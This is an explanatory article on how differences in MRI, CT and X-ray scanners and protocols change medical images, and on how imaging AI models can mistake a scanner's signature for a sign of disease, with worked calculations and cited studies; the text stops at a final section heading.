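# Scanner and Protocol Differences in Medical Imaging AI: How They Shift Data and Pass for Disease

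## How scanners and protocols shape a medical image

Medical imaging AI is software, usually a neural network, that takes an X-ray, CT or MRI scan and returns a diagnosis, a measurement, or the outline of an organ or lesion. Developers train it on images that hospitals already hold, so the training data depend on the machines those hospitals owned and the settings their staff preferred. Two scanners, or one scanner on two settings, can produce noticeably different pictures of the same body. An *acquisition shift* occurs when two datasets differ in how the images were made but not in the patients' anatomy. A *scanner signature* is the pattern of noise, contrast, sharpness and geometry in an image that makes it possible to identify the machine and settings used.

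A neural network receives an image only as a grid of numbers. The tissue and the scanner both affect every number, and the grid does not show how much each contributed. The network can therefore lose accuracy on an unfamiliar scanner, or treat a scanner's effects on the image as evidence of disease.

Even scans of the same kind can differ in many ways. In *DSMRI*, a software framework for measuring differences between MRI centres, Kushol, Wilman and colleagues (2023) list the scanner's manufacturer, model, magnet strength and number of receiver channels, as well as flip angle, slice orientation, slice thickness and resolution. The last four are part of the *protocol*, the acquisition and reconstruction settings for an examination. Centres also examine different people. The word *site* covers the scanner, settings and patients together, so a difference between sites is harder to interpret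 than a difference between scanners.

### MRI: contrast depends on timing and on the magnet

An MRI scanner places the body in a strong magnetic field, which is 1.5 or 3 tesla (T) in most hospital machines. The field gives the hydrogen nuclei in water and fat a slight net magnetization along its direction. A radio pulse tips this magnetization away from that direction by an angle called the *flip angle*. The part of the magnetization perpendicular to the field then rotates and induces a voltage in nearby receiver coils, which is the MRI signal.

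After the pulse, the magnetization along the field recovers with a time constant called T1, and the sideways part decays with a time constant called T2. Both constants vary between tissues, which produces most MRI contrast. The *sequence* is the schedule of pulses and readings. Its *repetition time* (TR) is the time between one pulse and the next, and its *echo time* (TE) is the time between a pulse and when the signal is read. A short TR and TE give a T1-weighted image, in which the brain's white matter looks brighter than its grey matter and fluid looks dark. A long TR and TE give a T2-weighted image, in which fluid looks bright.

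One common T1-weighted sequence, the spoiled gradient echo, fires small-angle pulses in quick succession and destroys ("spoils") any leftover sideways magnetization before each new pulse. Once the signal settles, its size is

```
S  = M0 · sin(α) · (1 − E1) / (1 − E1 · cos(α)) · exp(−TE / T2*)
E1 = exp(−TR / T1)
```

M0 is the tissue's available magnetization, which rises with water content and field strength. α is the flip angle. E1 is the fraction of T1 recovery still to occur after one repetition time. T2* is T2 shortened by unevenness in the magnetic field.

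T1 is longer in a stronger magnet, so changing the field strength changes E1 and, through it, the contrast between tissues. *In vivo T1 and T2 relaxation time maps of brain tissue* (O'Reilly and Webb, 2021) reports T1 values of 275 milliseconds (ms) for white matter and 327 ms for grey matter at the very low field of 0.05 T. Values at 3 T are much longer and vary more widely. *Towards a barrier-free anthropomorphic brain phantom for quantitative magnetic resonance imaging* gives literature ranges of 700–1,700 ms for white matter and 1,000–1,800 ms for grey. *Relaxation time of brain tissue in the elderly assessed by synthetic MRI* reports averages of 904 ms for white matter and 1,747 ms for grey, which fall within those ranges and can serve as example values for 3 T. For 1.5 T, the table below assumes round values of 650 and 1,200 ms for illustration.

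With TR at 20 ms, the flip angle at 20°, TE too short to matter and equal M0 in both tissues, the equation gives these signals as fractions of M0:

| Field strength | T1 white / grey (ms) | Signal, white | Signal, grey | White ÷ grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 T | 275 / 327 | 0.190 | 0.175 | 1.09 |
| 1.5 T (assumed T1) | 650 / 1,200 | 0.117 | 0.075 | 1.57 |
| 3 T (stand-in T1) | 904 / 1,747 | 0.093 | 0.055 | 1.69 |

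Moving the same brain from a 1.5 T to a 3 T scanner raises the brightness ratio of white to grey matter by about 8%. Lowering the flip angle from 20° to 5° at 3 T cuts the ratio from 1.69 to 1.14, so in this example the flip angle affects the ratio far more than the field strength does. The 8% figure depends on the T1 values used to calculate it. Values from opposite ends of the published 3 T ranges would give ratios anywhere from 0.65, with white matter darker than grey, to 2.08. In the phantom paper, the artificial brain's white and grey materials had T1 values of 1,494 and 1,472 ms at 3 T. Each was within the published range for its tissue, but the two were so close that the materials would look almost the same with this sequence.

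The T1 of fluid, by contrast, barely changes with field strength. O'Reilly and Webb measured 3,695 ms for the fluid around the brain at 0.05 T, close to the 3,742 ms average in the study of older adults. Relative to M0, a stronger magnet therefore lowers the signal of grey matter a lot, white matter somewhat less, and fluid hardly at all, so no single rescaling of brightness can turn one image into the other.

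### MRI: noise, shading and reconstruction

The equation leaves out noise. Kushol and colleagues compute a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the average brightness of a small patch of tissue by the spread of values in the background. They compute a contrast-to-noise ratio by dividing the difference in average brightness between a tissue patch and a background patch by the spread in the background patch. A stronger magnet raises the signal, and so does a larger voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel). Halving a voxel's sides leaves an eighth of the signal. Averaging repeated scans reduces noise only by the square root of their number, so restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio would take 64 times the scanning time. Protocols differ in how they balance voxel size, noise and scanning time, so some produce grainier images than others.

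The main field is never perfectly even either. Near air-filled sinuses or metal, it is distorted, which bends the geometry of the image or blanks out parts of it. The radio field also varies across the body, more so at 3 T than at 1.5 T, so the flip angle in the equation and the resulting contrast differ from one part of the head to another. Receiver coils add gradual shading across the image because tissue close to a coil gives a stronger signal. All three effects depend on the hardware and on the patient's position in the scanner.

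What the coils deliver is not yet a picture. They sample the image's spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine components from which a computer can rebuild it; physicists call this space of raw data k-space. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, write the measurement as y = Ax + n. Here x is the image, n is noise, y is the raw data, and A stands for the physics of the scanner: the coil sensitivities, the Fourier transform that turns an image into frequencies, and the choice of which frequencies to sample. To save time, many protocols sample fewer frequencies than a unique solution needs. Many different images then fit the same raw data, and the software has to choose among them, often by minimizing

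```
‖Ax − y‖² + λ · R(x)
```

The first term penalizes an image that doesn't match the raw data. The second, R, penalizes an image that looks implausible by some standard, and λ balances the two. Parallel imaging, from the 1990s, uses the different viewpoints of several coils to fill in missing data, and the noise in its images depends on how the coils are arranged. Compressed sensing, from the early 2000s, uses an R that favors images that a few mathematical components can describe.

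Deep-learning methods replace the hand-made preference with one that a network learns from example images. In the type that Heckel and colleagues count among the best performers, the network alternates between steps that pull the image back towards the raw data and steps that remove noise and artefacts. Heckel and colleagues also reproduce a comparison of two reconstructions from the same raw data, acquired on a scanner with a field of only 0.0065 T. The ordinary inverse Fourier transform left a vertical streak across the slices, and a learned method called AUTOMAP removed it. Removing the streak improved the image because a hardware fault had caused it, but the example shows how much an image's appearance depends on software applied after the scan.

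Manufacturers then add their own processing steps, such as shading correction, distortion correction, interpolation to a finer grid, and smoothing or sharpening filters. The details are often proprietary, and a software update can change these steps even when the scanner's magnet and coils stay the same.

### CT: from projections to a slice

Computed tomography (CT) measures how strongly the body absorbs X-rays along many straight lines. A beam that enters with intensity I₀ leaves with a lower intensity I, and the logarithm of I₀/I equals the sum of the tissue's absorption along that line. The X-ray tube and detector rotate around the patient and collect one set of these sums, called a projection, at each angle.

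The simplest way back to an image is to smear each projection across the slice along the direction in which the beam travelled, and to add up the smears. This gives a blurred result, because the adding-up counts coarse structure too heavily and fine detail too lightly. *Filtered back-projection* corrects the balance first. For parallel beams in a single slice, the steps are:

```
1. Take the Fourier transform of the projection at angle θ:   P(f, θ)
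2. Multiply by the filter:                                    Q(f, θ) = P(f, θ) · |f| · W(f)
3. Transform back to get the filtered projection:             q(t, θ)
4. Sum over all angles:   image(x, y) = ∫ q(x·cos θ + y·sin θ, θ) dθ,   θ from 0 to π
```

The factor |f|, where f is spatial frequency, grows with frequency and so restores fine detail. It also amplifies noise, which is strongest relative to the signal at high frequencies. The window W(f) reduces the highest frequencies again. Together, |f| and W(f) form a filter called the *reconstruction kernel*. A soft kernel, suited to the liver or brain, falls off early and gives a smooth image with little noise. A sharp kernel, suited to bone and lung, keeps more of both the fine detail and the noise. A technologist can apply both kernels to the same raw data within minutes, and the choice can shift a measurement of disease even when the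 lung has not changed. Real scanners use fan- or cone-shaped beams and move the patient during the rotation, so their software is more complex, but the kernel has the same role.

Unlike most MRI, CT has a calibrated scale. In Hounsfield units (HU), water is 0 and air is about −1,000 on every scanner, which is a reason to expect models to handle a new CT scanner better than a new MRI scanner. But the values of some materials still depend on the *tube voltage*, usually between 80 and 140 kilovolts, which sets the energy of the X-rays. At lower energies, iodine contrast agent and calcium absorb relatively more, so the same contrast-filled vessel or calcified plaque has a higher value at 80 kilovolts than at 120, while water stays at 0.

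*Slice thickness* determines how much tissue is averaged into each pixel. Suppose a nodule 2 millimetres thick, at 0 HU, lies in lung tissue at −850 HU. A 1-millimetre slice through its middle shows the nodule at its true value. A 5-millimetre slice averages two parts nodule with three parts lung, so the nodule appears much fainter, at about −510 HU. But the thin slice collects a fifth as many photons, so its noise is about 2.2 times higher.

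That last figure comes from the rule that relates noise to *dose*. Under filtered back-projection, noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of photons, so quadrupling the dose halves the noise and cutting it to a quarter doubles it. Newer reconstruction methods loosen this link. Iterative reconstruction starts with a trial image, calculates the projections it would produce, compares them with the measured ones and corrects the image. It repeats these steps, usually with a penalty on implausible results much like the λ · R(x) term in MRI. Deep-learning reconstruction uses a network trained on examples to turn noisy data into something close to a high-dose image. Both methods can make a low-dose scan look smooth, and both change the texture of the remaining noise, so two scans with the same average noise may still differ in grain.

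### How much CT practice varies now

Dose is the best-documented of these settings because radiation carries a small cancer risk that regulators want to reduce. Dose also affects image noise, so differences in dose are indirect evidence of differences in the images. A 2019 study in *The BMJ* examined more than 2 million CT scans from 151 institutions in seven countries and found that doses varied widely, according to *CT radiation dose levels vary widely, new study finds*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The University of California, San Francisco, where lead author Rebecca Smith-Bindman works, attributed the variation to the scanners' technical settings, and UCSF (2019) quoted her as wanting to learn how institutions "set up their scanning protocols in the first place". If so, local habit matters a great deal. *CT acquisition parameter selection in the real world* (Chu, Szczykutowicz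 and Stewart, 2024) examined those habits across 155 institutions and found that staff rarely change tube voltage, although it is one of the more powerful ways to change the dose.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, now has a quality measure for CT called ExRad. CMS's *Excessive Radiation Dose or Inadequate Image Quality for Diagnostic Computed Tomography* (2024) says the measure is needed because doses are "highly variable across patients, radiologists, and hospitals". The measure sorts scans into 18 categories and sets limits on dose and image noise for each. An evaluation of its first results, in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*, covered 783,634 adult scans from 254 hospitals and imaging practices over 16 months. UA.News' *ExRad study finds major differences in CT doses between facilities* reports that 30.7% of the scans,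 roughly 240,000, exceeded the dose limit for their category, while only 0.06% failed on image quality.

Facilities varied widely around the average, with the share of scans over the limit ranging from less than 1% to more than 90%. Within a single facility, the share typically differed by 74 percentage points between its best and worst categories. A hospital that scans heads at a modest dose may scan abdomens at a high one. The hospital's name is therefore a poor proxy for the settings, and training data needs to record the type of examination as well. Routine scans of the abdomen and pelvis, chest, and head made up 72% of the scans over the limit, so the problem is mostly in common examinations.

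Radiology Business' *Medicare proposal eliminates plan to make CT radiation-related quality measure mandatory* explains that reporting began on a voluntary basis. Early participants may therefore not be typical of US practice. A dose over the limit also doesn't indicate which kernel or reconstruction method was used. The survey shows that protocols differ widely, but not how different the finished images look.

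Doses also change over time. A study in the journal *Radiology* compared 5,234,285 CT examinations of adults in 2025 with a similar survey from 2014. Hall (2026), in *New Study Shows Substantial Decline in CT Radiation Dosing for Adults*, reports a 9.3% fall in the volume CT dose index, the standard measure of a scanner's radiation output. UW Medicine's *CT scan radiation doses fell substantially in past decade*, a university press release, cites a radiology specialist who credits the decline to advances in scanner technology, training, dose monitoring and settings better fitted to each patient. An archive from the mid-2010s is likely to hold images from higher-dose protocols than a hospital runs today, so a model can encounter an acquisition shift even in the hospital that supplied its training data.

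### X-ray and mammography: the detector and the finishing

Plain radiographs vary between systems, even though each is a single projection with no reconstruction from many angles. Much of the variation comes from the detector. Older systems expose a phosphor plate that a separate reader scans with a laser. Most newer ones use a flat panel. In an indirect panel, a layer of crystal turns X-rays into light, and a sensor beneath it turns the light into charge. The light spreads a little before it reaches the sensor, and this softens the image. A direct panel, common in mammography, converts X-rays straight into charge and keeps edges sharper. Pixel size, noise and sensitivity to different X-ray energies also vary with the detector's design.

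The larger differences arise after the detector has recorded the X-rays, when software processes the image. The raw output is flat, grey and hard for a radiologist to read, so the manufacturer's software compresses the range of brightness, lifts faint detail, sharpens edges, suppresses noise and applies a final brightness curve. Each company has its own method, seldom publishes it, and often lets hospitals adjust it to their preferences. Unlike Hounsfield units, the resulting pixel values have no fixed physical meaning. Two machines may record nearly the same X-ray pattern but display the lungs with quite different brightness and texture.

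Mammography depends even more on this processing, because radiologists use it to find tiny calcium deposits and faint distortions in soft tissue. The metals in the X-ray tube's target and filter shape the beam, compression sets the thickness of the breast, and the software typically brightens or darkens the thinner edge so that the whole breast is visible at once. Some systems also compute a synthetic two-dimensional mammogram from a series of low-dose views at different angles, which looks much like an ordinary mammogram but has a different texture. Hospitals usually archive only the processed images, and once the raw data are gone, nobody can reprocess them uniformly.

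### What the image file records

Hospitals store scans in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) format. Each file holds the pixels and a header, a list of labelled fields about the patient, the machine and the examination. Researchers who want to know whether two groups of images came from different scanners usually start with the header, which is helpful but incomplete.

| Scan | Fields that a header commonly contains | Facts that it often lacks |
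|---|---|---|
| MRI | Manufacturer, model, field strength, repetition time, echo time, flip angle, slice thickness, software version | Details of shading correction, smoothing and learned reconstruction; coil sensitivities |
| CT | Manufacturer, model, tube voltage, tube current, slice thickness, kernel name, sometimes the dose index | The filter curve behind the kernel's name; the inner workings of iterative or deep-learning reconstruction |
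| X-ray and mammography | Manufacturer, detector type, exposure settings, view, whether the image is raw or finished | The recipe for contrast, sharpening and noise reduction |

The DICOM standard requires some fields, allows others to be present but empty, and makes many optional. Each manufacturer uses its own code for kernel names, so a name from one company has no exact equivalent at another. Local staff type in the protocol name as free text, and two hospitals can give the same name to different settings. Manufacturers also store some information in private fields that outsiders cannot easily interpret.

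Even the information in the header may be gone by the time an AI developer gets the data. Privacy software strips fields that might identify a patient or hospital, and conversion to an ordinary picture format discards the header altogether. Routine preparation can also make a field useless for telling centres apart. Kushol and colleagues point out that image and voxel dimensions become identical for every centre once software has removed the skull from a brain scan or aligned the scan to a common template. Deleting the header doesn't change the image's noise, contrast or sharpness, so a developer can easily end up with images that still carry their scanner's signature but no record of which scanner produced them.

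### Measuring a model's performance

Developers fit a model to a *training set* of images with known answers, then measure its performance on a *test set* of images not used for fitting. If both sets come from the same hospitals, they share scanners. An *external test* uses data from institutions or scanners not used in training.

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that a model flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. Both depend on a threshold, the score above which the model's output counts as positive. The *AUC*, or area under the curve, is a threshold-independent measure of the probability that the model scores a random diseased case higher than a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation.

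A scanner change can affect AUC and specificity differently. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner and the model's score for every patient rises by 0.1. The patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUC on the new scanner does not change. But at the old threshold, more healthy patients count as positive, so specificity drops. If the test set mixes images from both scanners, the AUC can change too, because a healthy patient from the new scanner may score higher than a diseased patient from the old one.

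The usual measure for models that draw outlines is the *Dice score*, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If each outline encloses 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 0.8.

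## When a scanner difference becomes a disease signal

Identifying the scanner that produced an image helps a model predict disease only if some scanners in the dataset imaged a larger share of sick people than others. Whether they did depends on how hospitals assign patients to scanners and how researchers assemble their data.

### The causal diagram

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, use causal diagrams to describe these situations. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to take a different value would change the likelihood of B, all else being equal. For a disease that doctors confirm by some other test, such as a biopsy, the core of the diagram is

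```
disease → anatomy → image ← scanner
```

Disease changes the anatomy, and the anatomy and the scanner both shape the image. If sick people are no more likely than healthy people to be scanned on a particular machine, the machine's identity alone doesn't indicate whether a patient is sick, but it can still help a network interpret the image. For example, if a lung scan looks coarse and the machine uses a sharp kernel, the kernel may account for the coarseness, which makes disease a less likely explanation.

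The trouble starts when disease and image have a second connection that runs through the scanner:

```
disease → symptoms → choice of scanner → image
disease ← dataset → scanner → image
```

In the upper path, the disease affects which machine the patient goes to. In the lower path, the source dataset determines both how many people are ill and which machine scanned them. Strictly, a *confounder* is a common cause, which here would be the dataset. Imaging researchers use the word more loosely. For example, *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) counts scanner models and acquisition protocols as confounders because they correlate with both the image and the outcome.

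### How disease and scanner become linked

Referral is the most ordinary way for a scanner difference to become a disease signal. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied 23,602 hip radiographs from 12 machines at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. When it compared fracture patients with fracture-free patients who had similar symptoms and other traits, the odds of fracture on the top two machines evened out. This is consistent with staff having sent different kinds of patients to different machines.

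Portable machines make the link stronger, because staff take them to patients who are too unstable to go to the radiology department. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that most of Mount Sinai's chest X-rays were portable. The wards used Konica Minolta portable machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, and 41.1% of the portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, against 32.8% from the emergency department. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* raises a more extreme possibility, in which a hospital reserves one X-ray machine for its COVID-19 ward and a model can infer the diagnosis from that machine's signature.

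Researchers can also create a link between scanner and disease that exists in no hospital, by taking cases and controls from different datasets. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis of COVID-19*, most published COVID-19 X-ray studies took their comparison images from a collection of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. A model could separate the two groups by age, hospital or machine without learning anything about COVID-19. The same problem can arise in brain MRI. *Quantifying Confounding Bias in Neuroimaging Datasets with Causal Inference* (Wachinger, Gutierrez Becker and colleagues, 2019) lists 15 public datasets, including HCP and the Alzheimer's dataset ADNI. HCP has 1,113 people, none of them diseased, all scanned on a single customized machine. ADNI has 1,682 people from 62 sites, and 1,144 of them are diseased. If the two were pooled, every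 scan with the signature of HCP's scanner would come from a healthy person.

New equipment can have the same effect within one hospital. Suppose a study scans all its patients on the hospital's old scanner, then scans all its healthy volunteers two years later on a newly bought one. Images contain information about when they were taken. In the hip radiographs, which span 2008 to 2016, Badgeley and colleagues' model explained 39% of the variation in scan year.

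Even the selection of images can create a link between scanner and disease. Imagine 100 patients in each of four groups: diseased and healthy people on a sharp scanner, and diseased and healthy people on a blurry one. A curator discards the blurry scans except those from diseased patients, who are scarce. Of the 300 scans left, half of the sharp ones and all of the blurry ones show disease. Castro and colleagues call this selection bias and point out that it is hard to undo without knowing exactly how the images were selected.

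### Five kinds of shift

Castro and colleagues also classify the ways training data can differ from the data a model is later used on. Their classification depends on whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. The image causes the label if editing the pixels before labelling would have changed the label. Such an edit would have changed a tumour outline that an expert drew on the scan, but not a biopsy result.

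| Shift | What differs between the two sets | Direction | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | The anatomy of the people | Image causes label | Age, sex, diet, genetics |
| Annotation | The label that a given image receives | Image causes label | Grading policy, annotator's experience |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | Label causes image | Local disease rates, ratio of cases to controls |
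| Manifestation | How the disease shows in the anatomy | Label causes image | A disease that takes a different physical form |
| Acquisition | The image that a given anatomy produces | Either | Scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol |

An acquisition shift links the scanner to disease only when it coincides with a difference in who is ill. Castro and colleagues give the example of a prostate cancer model trained on high-resolution 3 T scans, mostly of younger men, and then used on 1.5 T scans of a population with a different age mix. They warn that the model may learn to treat image quality as a predictor of cancer risk. It could learn this only if image quality varied within the training data. If all the training scans were equally sharp, the 1.5 T scans would differ from the training data, but the model would not have learned to link image quality to cancer.

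Real collections often combine several shifts. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that all five shifts were relevant when a model moved between institutions. Masses were malignant in 36 of 78 test cases at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, iCAD. A model trained on all three datasets could score well on the iCAD cases just by recognizing where they came from.

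### What the scanner adds to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let d stand for diseased, h for healthy, s for the scanner and x for the evidence of disease in the image, such as the shape of a lesion. Then

```
P(d|x,s) / P(h|x,s)  =  [P(d) / P(h)] · [P(x,s|d) / P(x,s|h)]
```

Now assume that x doesn't depend on s once the patient's disease status is fixed. In that case P(x,s|d) equals P(x|d) · P(s|d), and the same holds for healthy patients. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

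```
log posterior odds = log prior odds + log LR(x) + log[P(s|d) / P(s|h)]

where LR(x) = P(x|d) / P(x|h)
```

The last part, the scanner term, is zero if a scanner imaged the same share of diseased patients as of healthy ones. Otherwise, it raises or lowers the score of every patient imaged on that scanner, regardless of how their tissue looks.

Suppose that 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy patients were scanned on machine A, and the rest on machine B. A scan from machine A then multiplies the odds of disease by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a scan from machine B divides them by 4. A patient whose probability of disease would be 50% without the scanner term scores 80% on machine A and 20% on machine B. In a population where 3% have the disease, a patient with neutral image evidence would score about 11% on A and 0.8% on B.

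If 80% of diseased patients were scanned on machine A and 80% of healthy patients on machine B, a model that uses only the machine would rank every patient from A above every patient from B. For a randomly chosen diseased patient and a randomly chosen healthy one, the probability that the first comes from A and the second from B is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the model ranks these pairs correctly. With probability 0.32 they share a machine, which is a tie and counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. A randomly held-out test set would give about the same AUC, because random splitting preserves the link between machine and disease. In a hospital where machine and disease are unrelated, the same model has an AUC of 0.50.

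Real models are more likely to mix both kinds of evidence. The table below adds a model that uses only the image evidence, with an AUC of 0.80, and one that uses the formula to combine that evidence with which machine took the scan. The calculations assume that log LR(x) follows bell curves of equal width in diseased and healthy patients.

| What the model uses | Machine A has 80% of diseased, 20% of healthy | Machine and disease unrelated (half of each group on A) | Machine A has 20% of diseased, 80% of healthy |
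|---|---|---|---|
| Machine only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Image evidence only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The combined model performs best in development but worse than the image-only model everywhere else. It does worse, rather than just losing its advantage, because the scanner term still raises and lowers its scores when the scanner no longer predicts disease.

Zech and colleagues found a real example, although it involved differences between whole hospitals and not scanners alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. Part of the gap in pneumonia rates arose because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia more liberally. The researchers then built training sets in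 which they controlled the pneumonia rate at each hospital. With 5% pneumonia at both, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the held-out images but was only 0.641 on those from Indiana. The inflation on held-out images is clear, but the apparent fall in Indiana is less certain because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

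### Two failures that can look the same

The assumption that x doesn't depend on the scanner is often false. A thick CT slice makes a small nodule look fainter, for example. Without the assumption, the formula becomes

```
log posterior odds = log prior odds + log[P(s|d) / P(s|h)] + log[P(x|d,s) / P(x|h,s)]
```

A learned shortcut comes from the scanner term, log[P(s|d)/P(s|h)]. The shortcut requires a link between scanner and label in the training data, and it inflates internal results. Loss of accuracy on an unfamiliar scanner comes from the image term, because the same appearance now indicates something different. A model trained on thin slices may miss nodules on thick ones even if every scanner images the same proportion of sick people and the model's internal results were accurate for the scanners it was trained on.

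Both failures can lower performance on an external test, so a low external score doesn't show which one occurred. A better way to find a shortcut is to test on familiar scanners after removing the association between scanner and disease. Badgeley and colleagues did this by selecting healthy patients who resembled the fracture patients in symptoms, demographics and hospital handling, including the scanner used. Their model's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.52. Unfamiliar scanners can't explain the drop, since the scanners were not new. But matching on patient traits alone had already lowered the AUC to 0.67, and the full matching covered many variables at once, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from the scanner.

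A shortcut can also go undetected in an external test. In a hospital with one scanner, the scanner may raise every score by about the same amount, which doesn't change the AUC. When Zech and colleagues trained a model on data from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, its AUC was 0.931 on the combined test set, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Models trained at only one of the hospitals did about as well there. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart, which doesn't help a doctor working in one of them.

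### Why training favours the scanner

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularize the term *shortcut learning*. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a small network learns to distinguish stars from moons. The stars always appear in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, size and position all predict the answer, so an ordinary test set doesn't show which one the network uses. When the researchers moved the objects, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

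Geirhos and colleagues argue that networks tend to settle on whichever predictive cue is easiest to learn. They attribute this partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Under cross-entropy, the correction from each image is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the true label, which is 1 or 0. In the 80/20 example, an untrained model predicts 0.5 for everyone, so every gap is 0.5. Once the model has learned to predict from the machine, the gap is 0.2 for the 80% of patients on the expected machine and 0.8 for the rest, an average of 0.32. This leaves less error to drive learning about the disease, and a perfect link between machine and disease would leave almost none.

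A model can often learn a scanner's signature more easily than signs of disease. A fracture line may cover a few pixels, appear in a small minority of images and look different in each patient, whereas noise texture and processing affect the whole of every image. In Zech and colleagues' sample of NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Developers commonly shrink radiographs to about 224 or 299 pixels a side, which can erase a fine fracture but leave the scanner's contrast and brightness in place. Collecting more images from the same sources doesn't remove the cue, because the new images repeat the same link between scanner and disease.

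This does not always happen. Badgeley and colleagues repeated their matching test on Gale and colleagues' hip fracture model from Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model had more fractures to learn from and used a high-resolution crop of the hip joint. The test was less strict because the Adelaide data had fewer recorded variables to match on, but an AUC of 0.99 makes it unlikely that the model relied heavily on the variables that were matched.

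*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of large pretrained networks, notes that the presence of scanner information in a network does not prove that the network relies on it. The review recommends stronger evidence from changing the cue, breaking its link to the label, or comparing the same tissue under different acquisition conditions.

### When each scanner saw only one class

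With an 80/20 split, the exceptions provide a way out. Healthy patients on machine A and diseased patients on machine B show what each factor does separately. If machine A imaged only diseased people and machine B only healthy ones, no exceptions exist. A one-number version of the problem is

```
brightness = a + b · disease + c · scanner
```

where disease is 1 for the sick and scanner is 1 for machine A. In this dataset the two variables are equal for every person. If the scans from A are 10 units brighter on average, the data establish only that b + c = 10. The disease may account for all of it, or the scanner may, or the disease may add 15 while the scanner takes away 5. These explanations make identical predictions for every image of the kinds in the dataset, and they disagree only about healthy people on A and sick people on B, of whom there are none. More scans of the same kind would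 measure the sum more precisely without dividing it. A neural network replaces brightness with thousands of features and has the same problem. A correction such as ComBat, which adjusts measurements for scanner differences, cannot know how much of the 10 units to remove.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, make the general point that for any training dataset, one can construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well. Choosing between these models requires something from outside the data, either new scans that fill the empty groups or an assumption. Cropping an X-ray to the lungs, for instance, assumes that anything outside them is irrelevant to the disease. Wachinger and colleagues tried a more abstract assumption, that the simplest statistical description of the data reflects the true causes. They used it to judge how far age and sex,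 rather than hidden confounders, explained the volumes of brain structures. The results were plausible, and the data from HCP's single scanner showed the least sign of confounding, but Wachinger and colleagues acknowledge that other modelling choices could lead to different conclusions.

In *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays of children from one dataset and adults from another, varying how closely the disease label followed the dataset. When all the sick people came from one dataset and all the healthy people from the other, the models correctly classified almost none of the cases in the missing combinations, such as healthy people from the dataset that had supplied only sick ones. With 5% exceptions to this pattern, they correctly classified 59% and 86% of the rare combinations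 among children but only 1% to 2% among adults. A few exceptions therefore make it possible in principle to separate disease from dataset, but may still be far too few. Because age, hospital and scanner all changed together, the experiment shows that models can mistake dataset differences for disease but doesn't measure how much the scanner contributes.

### Can the scanner be legitimate evidence?

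Scanner differences can be useful for predicting disease. If doctors send the patients they are most worried about to a particular machine, the choice of machine reflects their suspicion, and the scanner term in the formula is correct. A model that ignores it makes worse predictions for that hospital. Jones and Glocker prove a related result about patient attributes such as sex, and the logic carries over to scanners. If future data have the same distribution as the training data, removing information that an unrestricted model would have used can only discard something useful. Removal can help only when the link between scanner and disease will weaken or disappear.

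Links of this kind tend to change because they last only as long as the hospital's referral habits. A new machine, a reorganized ward or a different triage rule can end them suddenly. In the table above, the model that combines both kinds of evidence drops from 0.90 to 0.43 when the referral pattern reverses, although neither the disease nor the scanners have changed.

Even with stable habits, the scanner information may be of little use to the doctor reading the result. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a fully autonomous system can benefit from such cues, but a doctor usually knows already that the patient came through the emergency department. Suppose this knowledge multiplies the odds by 4, just as the scanner does. The model reports 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The doctor, assuming that the score reflects only the tissue, multiplies by 4 again and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. Badgeley and colleagues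 simulated this kind of double counting with patient traits such as age and recent falls. Combining the image score with the traits as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model that handled them jointly. The loss was small, but AUC measures only ranking and would not reveal overconfident probabilities. Badgeley and colleagues suggest models that take the clinical information as a separate input, so that a doctor can see how much of a prediction comes from the image.

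The objection also applies to only some of the routes. Referral and the use of portable machines reflect somebody's judgement about a patient. When a researcher combines sick adults from one archive with healthy children from another, the scanner difference reflects no such judgement, and the scanner term has no value in any hospital.

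## Experiments that image the same anatomy in different ways

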